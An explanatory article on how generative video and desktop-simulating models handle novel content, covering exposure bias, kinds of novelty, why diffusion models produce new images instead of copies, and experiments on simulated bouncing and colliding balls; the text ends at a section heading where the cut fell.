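# How generative video and interface models produce content absent from their training data

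## What it means for a model to generate something it was not trained on

Generative video models are neural networks trained on recordings of films, streets, video games or computer screens. They produce their own footage, either as a whole clip from a written description or frame by frame in response to a user. A few of these models generate a computer screen. As the user moves the mouse and clicks, the network draws the next frame of the desktop, with no operating system or program running underneath.

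Suppose such a model has learned only from recordings of one desktop. A user gives it a starting image that includes the icon of a program not shown in any recording, then double-clicks the icon. What will appear on the screen, and by what standard could anyone call it right or wrong?

A program that was never installed on the recorded computers can still appear in the training data. In *NeuralOS*, Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a desktop model that runs the game Doom by splicing fabricated footage of it into the training data, although nobody had installed Doom on the computers. The program in the example is absent from both the computers and the recordings, so anything sensible that the model draws for it must come from somewhere else.

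### How a video model learns and runs

A video is a sequence of pictures, called frames, and raw frames contain more numbers than a generator can process efficiently. Most systems therefore add one network that compresses frames into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and another that expands the latent back into pixels. The generator works only on latents.

A diffusion model creates a video by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. To train one, engineers add random noise to a latent and adjust the network until it can recover the clean version. Flow matching is a closely related method. While removing noise, the network also receives conditioning, which is all the other input that guides what it produces: a prompt, a first frame, earlier frames, or a user's actions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues,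 2026) separates conditions that specify content from conditions that control how a scene evolves. The same photograph can specify what a dog looks like or where the dog stands when the clip begins.

Many video models generate a clip of fixed length all at once. That is no use for a desktop, because the user has not yet decided where to click. An interactive model has to work autoregressively, producing one frame (or one short chunk of frames) at a time, each conditioned on what came before. Rivard and colleagues write the task as a formula:

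`P(x_1:T | a_1:T) = ∏ P(x_t | x_<t, a_≤t)`

Time steps run from t = 1 to T. The frame at step t is x_t, the whole sequence of frames is x_1:T, and x_<t is every frame before step t, including the starting picture. The user's input at step t, a_t, consists of the cursor position, mouse clicks and keys; a_1:T is all the input of the session, and a_≤t is the input through step t. P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, and ∏ multiplies the terms from t = 1 to T. The probability of a whole session of footage is the product of the probabilities of its frames, each given all earlier frames and all input so far. Because the network learns probabilities, two runs from the same starting picture can differ.

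A rollout is a long generated sequence in which each piece depends on the model's own earlier output. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) uses "rollout" only for sequences that a model generates and calls a sequence from the real environment a "trajectory".

During training, the earlier frames x_<t come from real recordings, but during a rollout they come from the model and include its small flaws. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *BAgger* (2025) attributes the rapid loss of quality in autoregressive video to it. *LongForcing* (2026) explains that appending each prediction to the history allows the video to continue but also allows error to accumulate. If each chunk contributes an error of size ε, then according to *Clean Forcing* (2026) the total over K chunks grows in proportion to K²ε. The growth is quadratic because a flaw in one chunk enters the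 history of all the later ones. As a rough illustration, if we count one unit for a chunk's own flaw and one for each flaw it inherits, ten chunks accumulate 55 units and twenty accumulate 210.

One remedy is to train the network to continue from its own output. This reduces exposure bias considerably, but *Relax Forcing* (2026) reports that it does not fully prevent the decline over long rollouts.

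### Right answers and consistent worlds

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations from which a model's training examples came. It is wider than the training data. If the desktop recordings show the cursor in thousands of places, a position between two of them may be missing from the data but still lies well within the distribution. An input or situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training distribution does not cover it, or covers it with negligible probability. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines test data as OOD when the joint distribution of inputs X and targets Y differs between the training and test datasets.

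The textbook case of out-of-distribution (OOD) failure is a classifier that mislabels an unfamiliar input. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of document images that researchers use to train classifiers to recognize categories such as letter, form and resume. It describes a test set of 1,002 documents that belong to the collection's categories but come from a different distribution. This is called covariate shift, which means that the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. A letter that looks unlike every letter in the training set is still a letter, so a classifier that labels it a form is wrong.

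There is no single correct window for the model to generate when a user double-clicks the unfamiliar program. Many different windows could open, and most would be acceptable. Wu and colleagues propose a standard that fits this situation, called world consistency. A clip is world-consistent if at least one possible history of the depicted world, obeying that world's rules, could have produced all of its frames. Temporal coherence, by contrast, requires only that neighbouring frames match smoothly. A clip can be smooth throughout and still fail the test of world consistency, for example if a room's furniture has moved by the time the camera returns. A hard cut between two shots breaks the smoothness without violating any rule of the world.

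Applying this standard requires somebody to state the rules. For the desktop, they would include that typed letters stay on the screen and that clicking the close button removes the window. An invented program that follows such rules is a good output, whatever the program is for. Nobody can compute world consistency directly. Wu and colleagues treat it as a target for evaluation, which benchmarks test indirectly by revisiting a place, temporarily hiding an object or intervening in the scene.

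Some requests for something new have only one correct answer. If the first frames show the position and speed of a ball, the laws of mechanics determine its path, and an experimenter can compare the generated path with the correct one. Much of the best evidence comes from cases like this.

One way generators fail at novelty is by reverting to something familiar. For example, a user double-clicks an unfamiliar icon, and the model generates a crisp, fully working file manager. Kang et al. (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, observed this tendency in models trained on simulated moving objects. They call it "case-based" generalisation, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example in a new situation. This failure is easy to miss by eye because the output looks excellent.

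A model can also draw something new but break the rules for how it should behave. For example, a generated window may open, but its text changes whenever the cursor passes over it. *Apple-π* (2026) tests for such failures in classical mechanics, using 400 videos of simple solids that fall, slide and collide. A model must reproduce numbers written on the first frame, find the relevant objects, choose the right law and generate the motion. The best of five video generators averaged 0.473 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even that overstates how well the models handle physics, because the average includes credit for reproducing the numbers. Wan2.2, for example, scored 0.645 for reproducing the numbers and 0.149 for the motion. The benchmark does not establish which scenes were new to the models, so its results show that they break physical rules but not how much novelty contributed to the failures.

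Generated content can also degrade over time. A new window may open and behave properly, but half a minute later its menus have dissolved into smears. This can happen to familiar content too, because the model generates each frame from its own earlier frames, and as their flaws build up they stop resembling any recording in the training data. The rollout can therefore move out of distribution even when the user does nothing unusual. A fair test of novelty compares new content with an equally long rollout of familiar content.

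### Six kinds of novelty

The label OOD does not specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about agents that learn by trial and error, whose OOD tests may change the starting state, observations, dynamics or reward. Video generation needs a similar breakdown, which an invented dataset can illustrate.

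A hypothetical training set contains 10,000 four-second clips. In each clip, one shape crosses a square arena 5 centimetres wide, seen from above. The shape moves in a straight line at a constant speed between 1 and 3 centimetres per second, and bounces off the walls at the same angle it hits them. It is a red circle, a blue circle or a red square, but never a blue square. A model trained on these clips could receive six kinds of request.

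| Kind of novelty | Request | What a correct clip shows |
|---|---|---|
| New sample of a familiar kind | A red circle at 2 cm per second, from a spot and angle found in no clip | Straight motion and mirror-like bounces |
| New combination | A blue square at 2 cm per second | The same motion, with colour and shape both intact |
| Value outside the range | A red circle at 6 cm per second | The same kind of path, at twice the highest speed in training |
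| Longer duration | A red circle at 2 cm per second for two minutes | Unchanged speed, size and colour after dozens of bounces |
| New object or application | A red triangle | Straight motion between walls; the effect of a corner hitting a wall is open |
| New rule | A red circle in an arena with gravity | Curved, accelerating paths, which no clip contains |

Almost everything a working generator produces is at least a new sample. Positions and angles vary continuously, so an exact repeat of a training clip would be surprising, and "absent from the training data" is in that sense a very weak claim. Handling a new combination of familiar attributes, called combinatorial generalisation, is more demanding. A training distribution might include many blue things and many squares but give blue squares zero probability, which makes them hard to class as either inside or outside the distribution.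 In their preprint, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) test such combinations separately from in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases. Success with a speed or a duration outside the training range is extrapolation.

The new rule differs from the other cases because the training data lead the model to the wrong answer. A model that has learned the toy world perfectly will draw a straight line where the correct path is a curve. It can succeed only if it gets information about gravity from elsewhere, such as the opening frames or other training, and failure would be little evidence that it hadn't learned the original world.

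Which kind of novelty an output shows depends on how one describes its parts. A triangle is a new object if the parts are whole shapes, but a new combination if they are edges and corners. The strange program on the desktop is a new application, but it consists largely of title bars, buttons and letters that appear often in the recordings. A claim that a model has produced something new is therefore only as clear as the list of what its training data contained. That list takes a few lines for the toy dataset, but nobody can write one for a large collection of internet video.

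### Where the new content comes from

If the toy model draws a flawless red triangle, an engineer may have fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small specialised dataset that contained triangles. The model may also be built on a backbone, a large pretrained video model, whose pretraining data showed thousands of triangles. Or the user may have drawn a triangle in the first frame, so the conditioning supplied the shape and the model only had to preserve it. If none of these sources supplied the triangle, the model generalised from circles and squares.

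In practice, the sources mix. On the desktop, the user's starting picture supplies the icon, the recordings supply the look of a window, and a backbone, if the model has one, may supply knowledge of what a calculator contains. Experimenters can partly determine how much each source contributes. If they control the training data, they can withhold all triangles, retrain the model and look for a difference. They can also search a published dataset for the content in question.

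Users can experiment with conditioning by changing the prompt, even when the company that owns the model reveals nothing about it. In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a generated apple that may fall because the model has captured the dynamics of the scene or because the text prompt specified it. An easy first test is to delete the word "falls" from the prompt.

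If a company does not disclose its pretraining data, outsiders cannot check whether the data contain the object or trick in question, which makes it very hard to tell pretraining from generalisation. Being unable to think of where the data might have included something is poor evidence that they did not. The document audit found an example of this problem in a far simpler setting. Several research groups had tested classifiers on receipts and business cards as OOD material, but the audit found both in the collection's own categories, receipts under "budget" and business cards under "resume". The collection had no published definitions of its categories, so the testers could not have known. With undisclosed internet video, researchers can at best invent tasks so odd that a recording of them is unlikely to exist. This makes it less likely that pretraining supplied the answer, but does not rule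 it out.

### Three senses of "world model"

One explanation for successful generalisation is that the network contains a model of the world it depicts. However, *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition and that findings on whether networks learn such models are mixed.

In the older machine-learning sense of the term, a system needs only to predict well to have a world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in *World Models* that Jürgen Schmidhuber described a control system with an extra module, the world model, that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. He and David Ha gave the idea its modern form in *World Models* (2018), where a small controller learns its task with the help of a large network that models the environment. By this standard, an interactive video generator has a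 world model to the extent that its frames are correct.

Accurate prediction can come from a very simple mechanism, however. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. The difference between a table and a model matters for generating new content because a table gives no prediction for a sequence it does not list.

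A stricter sense requires the system to track hidden state, meaning facts that affect what happens next but are not visible in the current frame. In the toy arena, for example, a circle might pass behind a grey panel, bounce off the wall there and come out again. To draw it at the right place and time, the model has to carry the circle's position and speed through frames that contain no circle. Some architectures have a dedicated store for hidden state. Wang and colleagues point out that most video models have none and use the sequence of past frames as the state, which makes long simulations computationally demanding and prone to losing earlier information.

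Li and colleagues look for state inside the network. They require that a simple function, such as a linear one, can read the state from the internal activations, and that no equally simple function can read it from the input. The pixels show the position of a visible red circle on a plain background almost directly, so finding that position in the activations is weak evidence. A circle that has bounced behind the panel is a far better test.

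In the most demanding sense, a world model represents causes. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) lists capturing an environment's causal structure, especially its physical rules, among the key objectives of world models, so that they can reason about situations beyond the data. Oh uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which rises from association (what usually goes together) through intervention (what happens if I do this) to counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). A model trained only on recordings may learn only associations. Suppose every fast shape in the toy clips happened to be red. A model could then use colour as a cue to speed and predict all similar clips without error, while being wrong about what makes things move. Repainting a slow blue circle red and watching whether it speeds up would expose the mistake.

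Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, so a network can satisfy it and still fail the repainting test. They do recommend another kind of intervention, in which the experimenter alters an internal representation to see whether the output changes. If it does, the representation has a causal role in the network, but this doesn't show that the network represents causes in the world.

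## Why diffusion models produce new images instead of copies

A generator can produce new images without having a world model in any of these senses. Most research on how this happens concerns still images, where researchers can show mathematically that a perfectly trained diffusion model would generate only copies of its training images. Real models differ from this perfect model in particular ways, and those differences determine what kind of new images they can produce.

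### Why a perfect denoiser copies

Training a diffusion model reduces the squared error when it estimates a clean image from a noisy one. Let x_1, ..., x_N be the training images, each a list of pixel values, and let x be one of them with noise of standard deviation σ added.

Many training images could have produced the same x, some more plausibly than others. If the noise is Gaussian and every training image is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from image x_i:

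`w_i(x) = exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − x_j‖² / 2σ²)`

Here ‖x − x_i‖ is the distance between the two images, which is small when their pixel values are close. An estimate D has an expected squared error of Σ w_i(x) ‖D − x_i‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible estimate:

`D(x) = Σ w_i(x) x_i`

The ideal denoiser outputs a weighted average of the training images. When the noise is strong, the weights are almost equal and the average is a blur. As the noise level σ shrinks, differences in distance affect the weights more. If x_i is farther from the noisy image x than x_j is, the ratio w_i/w_j falls to zero, so the nearest training image ends up with all the weight.

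Two one-pixel training images, black (−1) and white (+1), show the collapse in numbers. The factors that the two weights share cancel, leaving e^(x/σ²) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) for white and the mirror image of this for black. Subtracting the black weight from the white one gives the denoiser:

`D(x) = tanh(x/σ²)`

For a noisy pixel at x = 0.3, the output is 0.29 when σ = 1, 0.83 when σ = 0.5 and above 0.9999 when σ = 0.2.

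Each step of generation moves x towards D(x) and lowers σ. Any positive starting value ends at +1 and any negative one at −1, so the model never produces a grey pixel. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as positive feedback, in which the weight of a training image grows as x approaches it and pulls x closer.

A classifier can fit all its training labels and still label new inputs correctly. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that the same is not true of diffusion models, because one that has fully memorised its training set generates copies. A denoiser that was ideal for all possible faces would generate new faces, but training measures error only on the faces in the dataset. Something must keep the network away from the minimum of its training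 loss in a way that still produces coherent images, since arbitrary errors would produce smears.

### Assembling images from patches

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the new images to two limits of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The first is locality, meaning each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A network with these limits cannot compute the ideal denoiser, whose weights depend on the whole image.

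Suppose the training set consists of two images with two pixels each, (−1,−1) and (+1,+1). The ideal denoiser gives both pixels the value tanh((x₁ + x₂)/σ²), so they always end up the same colour. If a denoiser receives only one pixel at a time, its best estimates are tanh(x₁/σ²) for the left pixel and tanh(x₂/σ²) for the right. From a starting point of (−0.4, +0.9), the ideal denoiser leads to (+1,+1), because the sum is positive. Denoising each pixel separately leads to (−1,+1), which is not in the training set. With independent random noise in each pixel, half of all images generated this way would be new. For images of 100 pixels, two training images would yield 2¹⁰⁰ possible outputs.

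Kamb and Ganguli consider a model with two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Every pixel it generates is black or white and matches the majority colour of the patch around it. Real networks use larger patches, which rule out most of the combinations that small patches allow.

For the general case, Kamb and Ganguli derive the best denoiser that a local network can compute. Like the ideal denoiser, it takes a weighted average over the training images, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend only on the surrounding patch. If the network is also equivariant, the average runs over patches from every position in every training image. The weights still collapse as the noise vanishes, but those of distant pixels can collapse onto different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that when generation converges, each pixel equals the central pixel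 of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

Image borders weaken the equivariance. Most convolutional networks pad the edges of an image with zeros, so a patch near an edge contains information about its position, and the corner of a generated image is based only on the corners of training images. When Kamb and Ganguli removed this information by making opposite edges wrap around, a model trained on handwritten digits produced more texture and fewer recognisable digits.

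### How well the theory predicts real outputs

The patch theory predicts a specific image for any starting noise, so Kamb and Ganguli could compare that image with a trained network's output from the same noise. They did this for two convolutional designs, a ResNet and a U-Net, on four datasets, with 100 images for each combination. The table gives the median r² across pixels, where 1 is a perfect match. The "copying" columns show how well the ideal denoiser predicts the same outputs.

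| Training images | ResNet: patches | ResNet: copying | U-Net: patches | U-Net: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

CIFAR10 is the most convincing case, because copying predicts the model's outputs poorly there. On FashionMNIST, even a memorised image scores up to 0.80, probably because many shirts look alike. For the U-Net trained on faces, the version of the theory that takes patches only from the same position in the training images matched best. This U-Net can use information from the whole image, and eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout the dataset.

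One part of the theory, the effective patch size at each noise level, comes from measurements of the networks. Kamb and Ganguli had no way to predict these sizes in advance. They found that the patch size shrinks from a large part of the image to 3 × 3 pixels in the last steps.

The patch theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. The models trained on clothing sometimes generate trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the theory often produces the same faulty garment from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the network turns one region into a trouser leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere in the image.

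### When copying stops

Convolutional networks copy their training images if the dataset is small enough. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) measured how large the dataset must be before copying stops. They removed near-duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs, reduced the rest to 80 × 80 pixels and drew pairs of subsets with no image in common. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each subset, then generated images with both networks in each pair from the same starting noise.

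When trained on 1 to 100 images, each network reproduced faces from its own subset. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training image but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the images in their training sets. The networks had no training images in common, so copying cannot explain why their outputs were so similar.

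Kadkhodaie and colleagues report that the number of training images needed for this transition depends on the architecture, the image size and the data. Smaller networks trained on separate subsets of 20,000 bedroom images, each 32 × 32 pixels, produced outputs that agreed closely. The agreement is imperfect, and some pairs of faces stay alike for the first half of the denoising and then become different people. With only 100 bedroom images at the larger size, the outputs were visible combinations of patches from training images.

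*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) traces much of the agreement between the two networks to simple statistics of their training data. Large subsets of the same dataset have nearly the same average image and nearly the same correlations between pixels, and these statistics alone predict much of what the networks generate. Two networks can therefore agree closely without either having learned much about facial anatomy.

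Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute their networks' success to the denoiser preserving wave-like patterns that follow the contours and smooth regions of the image, and shrinking the rest. To test whether this behaviour comes from the network, they scrambled the pixels of every face with the same fixed permutation. The scrambled faces contain exactly as much information as the originals, and an ideal denoiser would handle them equally well. The trained network did much worse because it had relied on neighbouring pixels being related.

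Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. Kamb and Ganguli derive it from the design of convolutional networks, whereas *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that it arises from the images, in which nearby pixels are strongly correlated. The scrambled faces suggest that both matter. Scrambling moves the correlations to distant pixels, and a convolutional network is poorly suited to using them there.

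A single model can also copy and generalise at once. According to *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), copying disappears first where the training images lie close together and last where they are sparse. So a model trained on millions of pictures could produce new versions of common subjects while reproducing its few pictures of a rare one. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) followed models through training, including pairs trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces, and found that they generalise before they memorise, so stopping training early can prevent copying.

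### New combinations on request

Patch assembly explains how unseen images can arise from noise, but users usually ask for something specific, such as a small blue triangle. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied when a model learns to fulfil such requests. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures of simple shapes, conditioned on a code for shape, size and colour. The training set contained large red circles and three variations that each changed one property: large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles.

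The model had learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth epoch (pass through the training data), but colour took longer because most of the training shapes were red. Combinations that differed from the nearest training class in one property, such as small blue circles, appeared around the 20th epoch. The small blue triangle, which differs from every training class in at least two properties, appeared around the 40th.

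Small blue triangles appeared suddenly, although the model had learned the separate properties more gradually. Okawa and colleagues explain this by multiplication, since a picture counts as correct only if all its properties are correct. In their simplified model, each of n abilities has a probability p of being learned at each step, and the probability of having all of them after t steps is

`P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n`

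With p = 0.1, a single ability has a 65% chance of being in place after ten steps, but the chance that all three are in place is only 28%. After twenty steps, the chances are 88% and 68%, so the combination starts late but catches up quickly.

The choice of training examples can prevent this altogether. When the only small shapes in training were blue triangles, the model produced small triangles in response to requests for small circles. Further training on the missing combinations either failed to correct the error or overwrote what the model had already learned. The order of learning was broadly the same for photographs of faces, where the properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. Okawa and colleagues attribute the one exception to gender imbalance in the data.

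In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested whether models that generate scenes of simple three-dimensional objects could draw more objects than any training scene contained. Only some could. In those models, each part of the image depended only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the conditioning, a property called locality. When Bradley forced a failing model to work this way, it succeeded too. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that locality enables the generalization.

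### What attention adds

Many recent generators are diffusion transformers, which use attention instead of convolution. Attention lets every patch of an image draw on every other patch, which violates the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli tested their theory on a U-Net with added attention layers, trained on CIFAR10. The median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 that copying achieves. In the largest group of outputs, the network produced a coherent object that resembled the predicted mosaic but had a clearer outline and a smoother background, and the theory does not explain how it did so.

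Transformers often behave locally even though their design does not require it. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) links the locality of their attention to their ability to generalise. However, *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds that transformers do not appear to share the preference for wave-like patterns that Kadkhodaie and colleagues identified in convolutional networks.

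*How Do DiTs Denoise?* (Kang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) proposes a revised patch theory for transformers. In this theory, attention selects and combines the relevant context for each patch, and a multilayer perceptron, the network's other main component, predicts the clean patch from that context. Earlier patch theories use the same context for every image at a given position and noise level, but attention can choose different patches for different images, including patches that do not touch.

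Researchers restricted trained transformers to a limited set of patches and measured how much the denoising suffered. When little noise remained, the patches that attention had selected for the particular image worked best. Under strong noise, the nearest patches worked about as well or better. Patches selected by one model's attention also helped a separately trained model more than three times its size, which suggests that the useful context depends largely on the images themselves.

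Attention in these models is only partly local, though. *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting* (2025) found that 15 of the 28 attention layers in one transformer direct more than half of their attention to nearby patches. But in the same study, replacing all the attention with sliding-window attention raised the model's FID from 2.27 to 53.9. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Even the windowed model was not strictly local, because information can still travel across the image through successive layers, as *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes of a similar modification.

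*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) finds that denoising needs distant information only during a narrow interval of the process. Local denoisers suffice before and after this interval but must fail within it. The two-pixel example helps show why. At high noise, both kinds of denoiser output nearly grey pixels. At low noise, two pixels that already match will still match if they are denoised separately. At intermediate noise, each pixel settles on black or white, and denoising them separately can turn one black and the other white.

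### Long-range structure and motion

Patch assembly explains how a model can produce new appearances, such as an unseen face or a familiar texture in an unfamiliar place, but not why distant parts of an image fit together. In the two-pixel example, (−1,+1) is a valid new image if the pixels represent a car and the sky behind it, but a mistake if they represent the two legs of a pair of trousers, which should match. The patches contain no information that distinguishes these cases.

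Kamb and Ganguli tested their theory only on still images. For video, *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) measures copied content and copied motion separately. A clip can show a person who appears in no training video but repeat a movement from one, so an unfamiliar appearance is not evidence that the model generated new motion.

A patch theory of video might use small blocks that each cover a few pixels and a few frames. In the toy arena with moving shapes, these blocks could be enough to produce straight motion and ordinary bounces, since both are visible in a small area over a few frames. They could not be used to work out when a circle should emerge from behind a panel if the block doesn't include the circle going behind it.

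No block from the training clips shows a circle moving at 6 centimetres per second, so a mosaic of the closest matches would tend to show it moving at a familiar speed instead. Experimenters can check whether trained video models do the same by using simulated balls, whose correct paths they can calculate.

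## Bouncing and colliding balls: new combinations against new values

Kang and colleagues, who reported that video models imitate the closest training example, ran this check. They made every training clip themselves, so they knew whether a test used familiar values, a new combination of familiar elements or a value outside the training range. Their models predicted familiar values almost perfectly and handled new combinations better as the training data became more varied. The models failed on values outside the training range, however much data they were trained on.

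### The simulator and the models

The clips come from Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional scenes. The simulated world measures 10 × 10 units, and each clip covers 3.2 seconds in 32 frames. The clips show a single ball moving horizontally at constant speed, two balls of different sizes approaching each other and colliding without losing energy, or a ball with a horizontal starting speed falling under gravity. All balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass, and the frames contain everything a model needs to predict the motion.

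The training balls have a radius of 0.7 to 1.5 units and a speed of 1 to 4 units per second. Tests inside these ranges use pairs of radius and speed that don't appear in any training clip. Tests outside them use radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.0, or both.

Kang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers with 22.5, 89.5 and 310 million parameters on sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips. Each transformer started from random weights, so it had learned no physics from other videos. The only pretrained part was the network that compresses frames into latents, which stayed fixed. Each model received the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to determine each ball's speed, and generated the other 29.

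To measure the error, a program locates each ball by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels, then calculates its velocity from the change in position between frames. The error of a clip is the average difference from the correct velocity:

`e = (1 / N|T|) Σ_i Σ_t |v_i,t − v̂_i,t|`

N is the number of balls, and |T| is the number of frames in which they are fully in view. The velocity of ball i at time t is v_i,t in the generated clip and v̂_i,t in the simulator. For collisions, only frames after the impact count. The simulator's own clips of uniform motion have an error of 0.010 because the measurement is slightly inexact, so a model can hardly do better. Compressing and restoring those clips raises the error only to 0.0105.

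### Familiar and unfamiliar speeds

For uniform motion, the smallest model trained on the fewest clips had an error of 0.022 inside the training range. The 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips had an error of 0.012, close to the limit of measurement. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. A ball that is too fast or too slow by 0.427 units per second for the 2.9 generated seconds ends up 1.2 units from where it should be, roughly the radius of a training ball, compared with 0.03 units for an error of 0.012.

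More data and a larger model did not fix the errors at speeds outside the training range. As the dataset grew from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million clips, the 89.5-million-parameter model's error at those speeds went from 0.433 to 0.328 and then up to 0.358. A 456-million-parameter model did no better. The extra clips only added more speeds between 1 and 4, where the predictions were already accurate.

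In the collision task, Kang and colleagues also gave some models the starting state in numbers or in words. Outside the training range, the numbers raised the error slightly and the words raised it a lot. Reading the speed from the pixels is therefore probably not the models' main difficulty, although a number outside the training range is also an unfamiliar input.

### New combinations of objects

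To test new combinations, Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a simulator in which objects fall and hit each other. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as a jar, a standing stick or a fixed bar. They call each of the 70 possible choices of four kinds a template. They trained models on up to 60 templates, using 100,000 clips of each with varied object sizes and positions, and kept the other 10 for testing. Everything starts at rest, so the models received only the first frame.

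These scenes are too cluttered for a program to track the objects reliably, so ten people judged whether each clip obeyed the laws of physics.

| Training templates | Training clips | Model parameters | Judged wrong, familiar templates | Judged wrong, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
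| 60 | 6 million | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% |

The six templates in the smallest set already covered every pair of object kinds, yet two-thirds of the clips with new templates looked wrong. With 60 templates, the share fell to 10%. The smaller model did worse on the same data, so model size also mattered.

The number of clips grew along with the number of templates, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of variety and volume. But 100,000 clips per template reduced failures on familiar templates to 3%, so more clips of the same six templates would probably have added little. Kang and colleagues recommend increasing the diversity of combinations rather than just the amount of data.

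The judges passed a clip if it looked plausible, even if the objects ended up in different places than in the simulator. This test is more lenient than the velocity error, so the 10% is not directly comparable with the errors for single balls. Most of the failed clips showed objects disappearing or changing shape. In one, a ball passed through a solid bar, and in another, a stick fell to the ground and then stood up again.

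The models could also combine whole events. In one training set, each clip showed either a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, or the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. When both moved at once, the model predicted both motions correctly. Another model learned collisions and bounces from separate clips, then correctly showed a ball rebounding from the wall after a collision. However, when the bouncing clips used for training contained no red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after colliding. Kang and colleagues suspect the model was following training clips of a similar event without a red ball.

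### A gap in the training speeds

Kang and colleagues tested how a model handles unfamiliar speeds by removing the middle of the speed range from its training data. One training set contained only speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a speed between these two ranges, the generated ball's speed tended to shift towards one of them.

Suppose a ball starts at 2 units per second. In the three opening frames, which are 0.1 seconds apart, its centre is at 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. By inertia, it should keep moving 0.2 units per frame and reach 8.2 by the end of the clip, 29 frames later. The closest training speed is 1.25 units per second. A model that imitates it exactly will move the ball 0.125 units per frame, to about 6.0. The velocity error is 0.75 units per second, but the clip looks fine because the ball stays round and moves steadily after the third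 frame. The only visible sign of the error is the sudden slowdown after that frame.

When the gap was narrower, the model generated most of the missing speeds correctly. It also improved when the researchers put back some of the missing speeds without increasing the total number of clips. So the model can interpolate between speeds that are close enough together, which it could not do if it only copied its training clips.

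Kang and colleagues removed square blocks of starting-speed combinations for the two balls from the collision training clips. They report that when training data surrounded a missing block, errors on the missing combinations stayed close to those on familiar ones, even when the block was very large. Errors were large beyond the outer edge of the training data.

The success with large blocks is compatible with the failure in the wide gap because the two tests remove different things from the training data. Suppose the missing block covers all collisions in which both balls start at 2 to 3 units per second. The training set still contains balls that start at 2.5, but only with partners whose speeds fall outside that range, so the test is closer to a new combination than to a new value. The gap in the single-ball clips removes the middle speeds altogether.

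Another experiment made the imitation easier to spot. One model was trained on videos of balls moving right at 2.5 to 4.0 units per second, and a second model was also trained on mirror images, in which the balls move left. When tested on balls moving at 1.0 to 2.5 units per second, the first model made them too fast. The second sometimes made a ball reverse direction right after the opening frames, which no ball in the training videos had done.

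A ball moving right at 1 unit per second is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left, so the reversals suggest that the model does not match clips by velocity alone. The slow ball moves only 0.2 units in the three opening frames, so its direction makes little difference to the picture. Kang and colleagues used mirrored clips by default in their other experiments, and reversals may have contributed to the large errors in those results.

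### Colour, size, speed and shape

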